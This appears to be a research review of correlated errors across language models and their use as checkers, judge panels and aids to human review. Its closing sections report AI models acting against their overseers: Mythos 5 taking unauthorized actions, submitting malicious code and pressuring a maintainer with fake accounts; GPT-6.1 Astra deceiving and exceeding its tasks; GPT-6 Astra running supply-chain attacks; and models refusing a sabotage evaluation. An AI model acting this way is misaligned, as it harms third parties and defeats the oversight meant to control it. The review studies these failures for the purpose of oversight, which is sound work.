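*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines a similar problem in rough numerical estimates. Errors on the same item had an average correlation of 0.83 across 105 pairs of models, but extreme quantities inflated this figure. More robust calculations gave 0.64 to 0.67. Removing the tendency for errors to vary with the size of the quantity left a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, so these models share errors on particular items. In three of the four sets of results, averaging the models' estimates removed almost none of the bias.

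Correlated decisions can matter even when no model is wrong. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen language model to pick the best quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had chosen at random. This result measures how much the models agree rather than how often they err, since models that ranked applicants perfectly would all choose the same quarter and leave 75% with no interview.

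### Why one study found so little overlap

The 60% agreement on HELM measures something different from the finding by Tan and colleagues that Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong, and compared one answer from each. Tan and colleagues started from one model's self-consistent errors, meaning wrong answers it gave repeatedly, and included those on questions the other model answered correctly. They counted an overlap only when the second model was also wrong, gave the same wrong answer and kept giving it. For example, if Llama were wrong on 40% of Qwen's self-consistent errors, gave the same answer on 40% of those, and repeated it consistently in 60% of the matching cases, the overlap would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 9.6%, even though each step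 shows substantial agreement.

The question format also affects how often two models would give the same wrong answer by chance. HELM's questions have only three wrong options, while Tan and colleagues used free-text questions, which have far more possible wrong answers, so an overlap of 9.6% there could be far above chance. Both results can therefore be right, and a second model can catch many of the first model's repeated errors even if the two often agree when both are wrong.

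### Hard items, bad answer keys and shared training

Difficulty alone can produce high error consistency, as the work on software showed. Suppose two systems always get the same 80% of items right, and each has an independent 50% chance on each of the rest. Each system is then 90% accurate, and both are wrong together on 5% of items. Their kappa is again 0.44, even if neither copied the other and their training was entirely different.

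Difficulty can also affect which wrong answer a model chooses. If a question has one especially tempting wrong option, many models may choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by comparing the wrong answers each pair of models shares with a baseline for that question, calculated without the pair. This isolates the agreement specific to the pair. But it also removes agreement on mistakes that most models learned from the same text, so it can't separate naturally tempting options from widely shared misconceptions.

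Comparing networks with people can help show whether systems fail on the same items because the items are hard or because the systems are alike. If some pictures were harder for everyone, people and networks should have failed on the same ones. In experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, the networks' errors resembled one another far more than they resembled people's, which suggests that something in the networks' common design or training was responsible. Goel and colleagues offer weaker evidence about language models. They found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains why similarity rises with accuracy.

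When a benchmark's answer key is wrong, all the models that give the right answer are marked wrong together. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's questions have wrong keys, two models give the true answer to all of these, and their errors on the other questions are independent. If each model errs on 30% of those other questions, the wrong keys raise kappa from 0 to 0.07. If each errs on 2%, kappa rises to 0.60. Some of the similarity between very accurate models could come from the benchmark. Wrong keys are unlikely to explain most of the results above, since many of the models were wrong far more often than any plausible answer key. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of items as possible mistakes, and removing them changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%.

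The format of the questions can itself create patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that differences in overall skill didn't explain. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, which persisted for the same letters when Ali rotated the options. This pattern depended on a single small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Evaluators who measure agreement on wrong answers should therefore rotate the options too.

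The evidence that shared training leads to shared errors is strongest for models with a known connection. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared base architecture added 8 points to agreement on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy, company and size. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used probes of the models' internal activity and found an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. But in the study of numerical estimates, models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Nobody has separated the effects of shared text, similar designs and similar training methods on models from different companies.

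Testing before release could also make the remaining errors more alike. About half of the faults in the 1986 programs involved more than one program, and Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch unusual faults more easily than common ones. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to refine. But Ron and colleagues traced many of the coding agents' joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of that same specification. A firm that gives two models the same unclear refund policy could get the same mistake from both, even if they were trained very differently.

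### What the scores can support

Agreement on wrong answers becomes harder to estimate precisely as systems improve, because there are fewer items that both get wrong. If two systems are both wrong on 5% of 1,000 items, their agreement rate is calculated from only 50 items, and a rate of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points. The leaderboards have enough questions to estimate this rate precisely for most pairs of models, but a firm's own test may not.

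These measures can show differences between systems that accuracy misses. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 vision models with ten people on silhouettes. In 37% of model pairs, the more accurate model had lower error consistency with people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the error consistency between people. The test used 80 images, so some of the reversals may be noise.

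Scores for particular pairs of models are less stable than the general trends. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors on both leaderboards and in a set of résumé ratings, and Goel and colleagues found a similar trend within individual subjects. But in Madhyastha's comparison of 17 models, the overlap between errors varied substantially with the pair and the task. Two models that seem to fail on different mathematics problems could therefore fail on the same refund tasks.

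The training experiment comes closest to showing that similarity predicts an outcome outside the original test. Goel and colleagues measured similarity before training and the gain afterward, using different questions for each. Similarity still weakly predicted the gain after they controlled for accuracy. None of these studies followed a pair of systems in use to see whether a low similarity score before deployment meant fewer undetected errors afterward.

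A firm choosing a model to check its refund agent can run both on its own past requests with known correct decisions and count how many of the agent's errors the second model also makes. If the agent gets 50 of 1,000 requests wrong and the second model makes the same mistake on 30 of them, comparing their decisions can reveal at most 20 of the agent's errors.

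## Which measures help in designing oversight

A firm might have two models judge each refund request and send their disagreements to staff. The second model's value then depends on the rate of false agreement, which is the share of false claims that both models accept.

### A second model as checker

Consider only false claims, such as refund requests that break the firm's policy. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of them that the two models wrongly accept, and record each verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The chance that both verdicts are wrong is p₁p₂ plus the covariance of these records. The covariance is their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations, and a record that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This gives the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use:

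false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the firm's agent wrongly accepts 10% of these requests and the checker wrongly accepts 5%.

| Correlation between errors | False agreement | Share of the agent's errors that the checker misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.69, the highest possible here | 5% | 50% |

False agreement can't exceed the lower of the two error rates, so the correlation can't exceed 0.69. Which model does the checking also matters. If the agent has the 5% error rate and the checker the 10%, false agreement at a correlation of 0.3 is still 2.5%, but that is now half of the agent's errors. At a correlation of 0.69, the checker would catch none of them.

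A more accurate checker can help as much as a more independent one. At a correlation of 0.3, halving the checker's error rate from 5% to 2.5% lowers false agreement to 1.7%. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 instead gives 1.8%. A firm that accepts a less accurate checker because it comes from a different developer may therefore gain nothing.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing a checker from another model family helps. They had 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge the same claims from five datasets, and read the verdicts with probes. Errors were less correlated across families than within them, but false agreement hardly changed. With one type of probe it was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another, 8.4% and 8.9%. About half of false agreement came from p₁p₂, which doesn't depend on the correlation, so the lower correlation alone reduced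 false agreement by only about one percentage point. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a firm learns far more by testing a pair than by knowing who made the models.

Replacing the models' text answers with probes lowered false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, with both methods set to accept claims equally often. Nearly all of this gain came from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers. These results may understate the problem for a checker that reads another model's work, because here both models judged fixed claims. The researchers also switched off reasoning in the six models that could use it.

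### A minimum that needs no answer key

Calculating false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, and a firm often doesn't know this for its current cases. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to set a lower bound on false agreement without that knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask each model about the two separately. Exactly one is true, so if two models each accept both claims, they must have made the same error. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is the lower bound, which the researchers call the consistency floor.

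Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other four pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent, so they look the same as the answers of two models that are right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no statistic computed from the verdicts can separate shared errors of this kind from correct answers without an assumption about which claim is true.

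The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends on how often the models contradict themselves. With text answers, this share was 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, mainly because the models said yes too often. After a correction for this, it was 30% to 78%. With the correction, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false on three of the four datasets, and the floor alone was enough to prove that at least 2% to 11% were false.

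A high floor is therefore a reason to distrust a pair of checkers. A pair with a low floor can still share many errors, because models that have learned to answer opposite claims consistently will have a floor near zero regardless. The method also fails if the paired claims aren't true opposites. For example, "This customer is owed a full refund" and "This customer is owed nothing" can both be false, so a firm would have to check its pairs for this.

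### Panels of judges

Adding more models is a natural response to shared errors, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much it achieves. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The denominator is the design effect used earlier for clustered test items, with judges in place of items.

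Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labeled each item, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, no panel, however large, can be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

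| Task (1,000 items each) | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task with other sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which of two explanations fits better? | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two responses is better? | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

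Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. On the first task, the judges all agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Giving more weight to accurate judges barely helped. Across the four tasks, the stable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted for independent judges.

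The comparison with the best judge slightly understates the benefit of panels, because picking the best judge requires an answer key. The average judge on the first task was 67.5% accurate, so a firm choosing a judge at random would have gained 4.5 percentage points on average by using all nine instead.

The reference answers are a more serious concern. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and on these the models' answers may reflect a shared, reasonable reading that the majority didn't hold. When all nine models were wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", which suggests that the models all applied a broader definition of the term. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and the last task in the table, which has fixed answers, gave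 the lowest figure.

### Items that every model gets wrong

A panel of models can't choose the right answer if none of them gives it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that if all the models fail on a share β of items, no method that selects one of their answers can be more than 1 − β accurate. This limit applies to majority voting and to routing, in which a program sends each item to the model it expects to do best. For example, if a firm's best model gets 95% of requests right and all its models fail on the same 2%, voting or routing can't raise accuracy by more than three percentage points.

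Correlations between pairs of models don't determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the items, and consider two ways their errors could fall:

| | Pattern of errors | All three wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | all three wrong on a quarter of items, exactly one wrong on the rest | 25% | 75% |
| Case 2 | none wrong on a quarter of items, exactly two wrong on the rest | 0% | 25% |

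In both cases, each pair of models is wrong together on 25% of items, as it would be if their errors were independent. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, and the formula gives three effective votes. Yet majority voting is right three times as often in the first case as in the second. The example also shows that β is only a lower limit on failure. In the second case β is zero, so a perfect router would never fail, but majority voting does worse than any single model.

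Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, and a more detailed version predicted 2.3%. All 18 models tested on 63 hard programming problems failed the same five. These counts are small, and the 95% interval for the mathematics result runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The answer keys for some of the 17 mathematics problems may also be wrong.

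Chen found that the number of questions every model gets wrong depends on the question format. Of 79 multiple-choice GPQA questions, none was missed by every model. When Chen removed the options and had five language models mark the written answers, all the models failed the same ten questions. Part of the reason is that in a large pool some model will pick the right option by luck. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million. A β of zero on a multiple-choice test therefore gives a firm little reassurance, because the firm can't tell which model guessed right.

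In practice, combining models fell well short of the limit. Chen tried four routers on a pool of 15 models, and none did clearly better than always using the best model. Majority votes among three models were less accurate than the best of the three, by an average of ten points on a difficult test and two on an easier one. But when the three models had similar accuracy, a vote among them beat a vote among three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

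### Choosing a panel by how its members write

If accuracy is similar, then, it helps to pick models that fail differently. Tieman and Markou, in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to do this without an answer key. Their measure uses file compression. A compression program shortens text by exploiting its patterns, so two texts with the same patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed apart. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, then

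compression distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

where xy is the two texts joined together. If two responses each compress to 1,000 bytes and the joined text compresses to 1,600, the distance is 0.6. If the joined text compresses to 1,100, the distance is 0.1.

Two responses can also be close because they have similar lengths or use the same characters. To remove this effect, the researchers shuffled the characters of each response and recalculated the distances. They kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts didn't predict, which reflects the order and structure of the writing.

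One study compared how 38 models structured their responses to 100 open-ended prompts, then tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs of models that differed more in structure gave the same wrong answer less often. The average rank correlation between structural difference and shared errors was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. It shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 when the researchers measured meaning with better embedding models. Similarity of meaning didn't help predict shared errors after they accounted for structure.

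The researchers then picked the 200 most diverse panels of five models and compared them with equally capable panels. A panel gave an answer only when at least three members agreed. The diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from the other panels. They also gave 72.4 correct answers, compared with 71.6. About a third of the reduction in wrong answers therefore came from leaving more questions unanswered. When the rule required four members to agree, the diverse panels answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they did answer.

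This gain is small, but it takes little effort to obtain because a firm can calculate the score from ordinary responses. It is unclear whether the gain would carry over to agents, since all ten benchmarks have short, fixed answers. The measure also predicted shared errors less well when it used two common compression programs, gzip and bzip2.

### Where these results agree and conflict

Every study that compared model families found that having different developers is only weak evidence that two models make different errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. A panel with one judge per family was worth only 1.93 independent votes. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company had only a small effect.

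Kohli and Chen agree that a panel's vote rarely does much better than its best member. Tieman and Markou compared diverse panels with other panels, not with the best single model, so their results don't contradict this.

The studies disagree about the value of pairwise correlation. Kohli recommends routinely calculating effective votes for any panel, while Chen argues that no pairwise figure can show how often a whole panel fails. Both positions are defensible because they concern different questions. For two models, the error rates and the correlation determine the rate of false agreement exactly. For larger panels, effective votes are a quick way to detect redundant judges, but a firm also has to count how often all the judges fail together. Both calculations use the same labeled cases, so there is no reason to do only one.

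Kohli's data also cast doubt on Chen's conclusion that joint failure is mainly a problem of open-ended questions. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items that had only three possible answers. Pool size probably explains much of the difference between the two findings. Chen's 15-model pool failed together on six of 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, while the 67-model pool failed together on one of 124. Most firms will use a handful of checkers, so results from the smaller pools are more relevant to them.

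### Whether people can learn where a system fails

A human reviewer can correct a system only by noticing or anticipating its errors. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic experiment on this. Participants watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line while an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. They could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned four cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The participants had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could score well only by learning when Marvin failed.

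The researchers varied how simple Marvin's pattern of errors was. In a simple version, Marvin failed on every object with two particular features, such as small circles. In a more complex version, it failed on two such groups. Teams earned more when the pattern was simple and when the objects had fewer features.

They also varied how regular the errors were. In every version, the best strategy was to accept Marvin's verdict outside the group and press the button inside it, because accepting pays off whenever the chance of error is below 20%. When Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects in the group and never outside it, participants learned more slowly but still improved. When it failed on 85% of the objects in the group and 15% of the others, the scattered errors kept participants from discovering the strategy, and the share of good decisions stayed near 50%.

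Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can produce different team results. Their experiment makes human reviewers look better in some ways, because participants learned the right answer after every decision and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter. It also had only 25 people per version, too few to detect small differences. A 2021 review of research on explainable AI, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, describes a similar result from a simulated battle. The researchers planted faults in the AI, such as failing when an enemy was in the lower left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Participants who understood a fault could lure the enemy elsewhere before handing control to the AI.

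Two measures from earlier sections correspond to what Bansal and colleagues varied. Failure clustering shows whether errors fall into a few kinds of case that staff could learn, and outcome consistency shows whether the system fails on those cases every time. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, System A always fails on the same 20 items, but if those items have nothing visible in common, its errors will seem random to staff. Churn matters too, because a new version can fail in places where staff have learned to trust the old one. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which an update that made the AI more accurate could make the team perform worse for this reason.

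### Errors that people don't expect

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied whether language models fail where people would expect them to. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing, and asked people how hard the items seemed. The models failed more often on items that seemed hard, but they also failed on some that seemed easy. Newer models had improved mainly on the harder items. They also declined fewer questions, and many of the answers they gave instead were plausible but wrong.

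In a second study, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. Easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check, were the only items on which they rarely accepted a wrong answer. The models date from 2020 to 2023 and had neither tools nor long reasoning, so their failures on simple sums don't reflect current models. The finding about reviewers may be less dated, because it concerns how easily people can check an answer. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also reports that fluent writing and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators.

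*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out that few recent experiments examine how people respond to different patterns of error. The closest is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), in which 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Participants saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where they would earn 50 cents for each success.

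Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen it fail on complex ones, but the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more, as earlier studies had suggested.

People also seem to have adjusted too little to the number of failures. If the tool's success rate had carried over to the new diagrams, a chance at 50 cents would have been worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five, but bids fell by only six cents. This comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, so it doesn't show whether people could predict which diagrams the tool would get wrong.

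Human checkers may also share errors with models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and language models everyday problems of cause and effect, and changed single words so that the right answer changed. The same changes tended to cause errors in both. People who answered a question wrong the first time were more likely, by a factor of 3.8, to answer it wrong the second time, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their errors. Geirhos and colleagues had found little overlap between the errors of people and those of image-recognition networks, so how far people share a model's errors probably depends on the task. The formula for false agreement also applies to a person and a model, so a firm can use it to test its reviewers.

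### Sending doubtful cases to people

Few firms can afford to have staff check every case, so a common approach is to review those about which the system is least confident. How well this works depends on discrimination, the AUROC of the confidence score, which was too low to be useful for most agents on the Princeton study's airline tasks. Confidence scores based on agreement between repeated answers also miss errors that the system makes consistently.

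Gorbett and colleagues tested several ways of finding false agreements among the claims that two models had accepted. One simple method flags the claims where the less certain of the two probes scores closest to the threshold. Among the tenth of claims it flagged, 23.2% were false agreements, compared with 10.2% of all accepted claims. At these rates, about 102 of 1,000 accepted claims would be false. Reviewing the 100 flagged claims would find about 23 of them, compared with about ten for 100 random claims, and would leave 79 undetected.

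With one type of probe, a detector trained on known false agreements did better than the simple method, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.71. On datasets it had not seen in training, its AUROC fell to about 0.64, and on one of them 40% of the claims it flagged were wrong, compared with 36% of randomly chosen claims. The best results, an AUROC of 0.90, came from ranking the same claims with a more accurate probe trained only to tell true claims from false ones. This again suggests that a better checker helps more than a clever way of combining two weak ones.

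### Matching measures to oversight choices

| Oversight choice | Measure that informs it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A second model | False agreement on the firm's own cases, with the consistency floor as a minimum where there are no labels | Strong for the formula, and good that model family is a poor substitute for testing |
| A panel of models | Effective votes, and the share of cases on which every member fails | Good that panels are redundant, weaker for the rate of joint failure, which rests on few cases |
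| Choosing the panel's members | Accuracy first, then compression-based diversity | One study, with a small but fairly consistent gain |
| Human review of doubtful cases | AUROC of the score that picks the cases, and failure clustering | Mixed, because scores often work poorly on new kinds of case and the experiments on learning error patterns are small and artificial |
| Random audit | Error rate among accepted cases | Strong, because it follows from random sampling, provided the auditors are right |

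None of these studies followed an oversight system in use, so their evidence concerns errors on test items. A firm can partly fill this gap by auditing its own system. If staff check 300 randomly chosen decisions that both models accepted and find no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate among such decisions is below 1%. If the true rate is 10%, the estimate from an audit of that size will typically be within two percentage points of it.

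Random audits find fewer errors per hour than reviewing the cases that a good score marks as doubtful, but they are the only option in the table that also samples cases where every model is confidently wrong. They also supply the correct decisions needed to calculate the other measures. If a firm's staff check only the cases where its models disagree, the firm never collects the correct decisions for the cases where the models agree, so it can't calculate false agreement.

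## Which measures should inform deployment

After designing its checks, a firm still has to decide whether to deploy its refund agent and on what terms. It can let the agent act alone or require approval, allow retries, keep some requests away from it, or replace it with a newer version. These choices depend on how much errors cost, which accuracy and consistency don't measure. Both count a $10 overpayment and a $100,000 payment to the wrong account as one error each.

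### What an error costs

Severity is the amount of harm an error causes. Suppose an agent makes errors on 200 of 10,000 tasks. If each error costs $10, the total is $2,000. If two of them cost $100,000 each and the rest cost $10 each, the total is $201,980. The agent's accuracy and outcome consistency could be the same in both cases.

Engineers often estimate risk by multiplying the chance of a failure by its average severity, and Rabanser et al. and Pan et al. both use this formula for AI. The risk in the example is 20 cents per task in the first case and $20.20 in the second. This average is enough for a firm that can absorb an occasional large loss, but it can mislead one that can't, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing $20 million has the same average as a guaranteed loss of $20.

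### An attempt to measure severity

*ERRORQUAKE* (Jason Wang, 2026) compared the severity of errors in 21 open-weight models. The models answered 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, including law and finance. Other language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | |
| 1 | One wrong detail in an essentially correct answer | A wrong middle name |
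| 2 | A wrong claim that a typical reader would rely on | The wrong year for a major event |
| 3 | An answer built around a wrong central claim | The wrong law |
| 4 | A largely invented answer, stated without any doubt | A court case that never happened |

To summarize each model's scores, Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm

Here N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. If b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity, but if b is 0.5, they become only about three times rarer, so severe errors are a larger share of the total.

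Of the 210 pairs formed by the 21 models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but 95% intervals for b that did not overlap. That count uses what the paper calls human-consensus scores. With scores from language models, there were only 31 such pairs. The paper gives little detail about how people produced consensus scores for 186,521 answers. In the human study it does document, three experts scored only 519 answers from 15 of the models. The average of their three scores was reliable (an intraclass correlation of 0.85), and their scores ranked the models by b much as the language models' scores did (a rank correlation of 0.89). But about 35 answers per model are too few to estimate b precisely.

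The values of b are also hard to compare because the fitting program chose a different minimum severity for each model. For DeepSeek-V3.1, b was 0.94 using only errors that scored at least 2.5, while for DeepSeek-V3.2 it was 0.60 using every error. Their intervals don't overlap, but the difference shrank to 0.006 when Wang fitted both models above the same minimum. The paper's leading example has a similar problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral 14B both had an error rate of about 59%, and their b values were 0.66 and 1.12, yet each made 17 errors with a severity of 3 or more in about 4,000 answers.

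Direct counts of severe errors better support Wang's main claim. Among pairs of models with similar error rates, 58 differed significantly in how often they made errors scoring 3 or more. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next 80B had error rates of 61% and 59%, but in about 4,000 answers Llama made 39 such errors and Qwen made 13. Their values of b were nearly the same, so b did not reflect this threefold difference. The largest difference in the paper's table of severe errors is about 3.5 times, although the paper describes differences of an order of magnitude between models with similar accuracy.

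The absolute counts are probably too high. In a pilot with 100 answers, the language models gave a score of at least 2.5 to every answer that a human expert scored that high, but the expert agreed with only 18% of the models' scores in that range. The study also excluded proprietary models and reasoning models, and a language model wrote all the questions.

Wang also tried to predict severe errors on hard questions from the pattern of errors on easy ones. The predictions ranked the models only roughly (a correlation of 0.44). The predicted counts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true count for four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. A firm therefore shouldn't estimate its rate of severe failures by extrapolating from small mistakes on routine requests.

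A general severity scale also can't replace a firm's own estimates of what errors cost. An invented court case is harmless in a quiz but could ruin a legal filing. The refund firm can estimate the dollar cost of each error it finds in past requests, then compare agents by error cost per 1,000 requests as well as by error rate.

### Why tests miss rare failures

In the example above, two of the 10,000 tasks produced a $100,000 error. A test of 300 similar tasks has a 94% chance of containing no such error. If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing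 by testing alone that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic error.

Repeating the same tasks can add less evidence than running new ones. Suppose the 300 runs consist of five attempts at each of 60 tasks. If failures occur at random, as System B's do, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. If the agent always fails on certain tasks, as System A does, the extra attempts add nothing, and 60 clean tasks only limit the rate to about 5%. A firm that has seen no failures can't tell which case it is in, so it should use its runs on new tasks.

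In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often refused to take part. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so those runs give no evidence about sabotage and shouldn't count toward n.

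A failure rate also depends on the conditions. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts in which an earlier scan had found signs of internet access. The review found the four severe incidents the company already knew about and no others as bad. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The overall rate of four in 9.2 million is a poor guide to how often Claude fails under those conditions. The review could also have missed other incidents, even though it found all four known ones. A method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

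The rate was far higher in separate tests of models' hacking skills, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models had open internet access, and the testers had switched off some safety filters. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. Red Sky Alliance notes that AISI describes its overall figure as a count, not a rate. It can't be applied to ordinary use, where the tasks and safeguards differ.

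### Six decisions

| Decision | Measures that can change it | Measures that can't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model | Rate of severe failures in demanding conditions, and pass@k for dangerous abilities | Accuracy, outcome consistency |
| Let it act without approval | Severity, time taken to detect a failure, AUROC of its confidence | Error-incoherence |
| Allow retries | pass@k, and how often the check accepts a wrong result | pass^k |
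| Vote over samples | Error rate on each item, collision index | Agreement between samples |
| Exclude some inputs | Failure clustering, cost of errors by type of input | Overall error rate |
| Replace a version | Churn, weighted by cost | Difference in accuracy |

### Whether to release a model

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model promised a major improvement at working without human help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Greater ability didn't outweigh these failures and could have made them worse, since a model that can work alone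 for longer does more before anyone notices.

Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, attacked software outside the scope of its assignment in AISI simulations. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.) Withholding a model leaves its users with the previous one, which may have the same fault. A developer should therefore run both models through the same scenarios and compare how often each fails severely.

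AISI used repeated simulations to investigate its July incident, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). Rerunning the scenario helps to tell whether such an event was a fluke or part of a pattern. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently attacked in simulated versions of the test, even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

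These results point to a systematic fault, which a developer can work on. They don't measure how often such attacks happen in ordinary use, because AISI chose a scenario that had already produced an attack.

For dangerous abilities, pass@k matters more than average success, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. AISI reports such results as a number of successful attempts. In one result, quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), a version of Mythos broke through a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an estimated 92% chance of at least one success in five attempts. A customer who needed the model to succeed every time would find it too unreliable, since the same result gives an estimate of zero for pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed.

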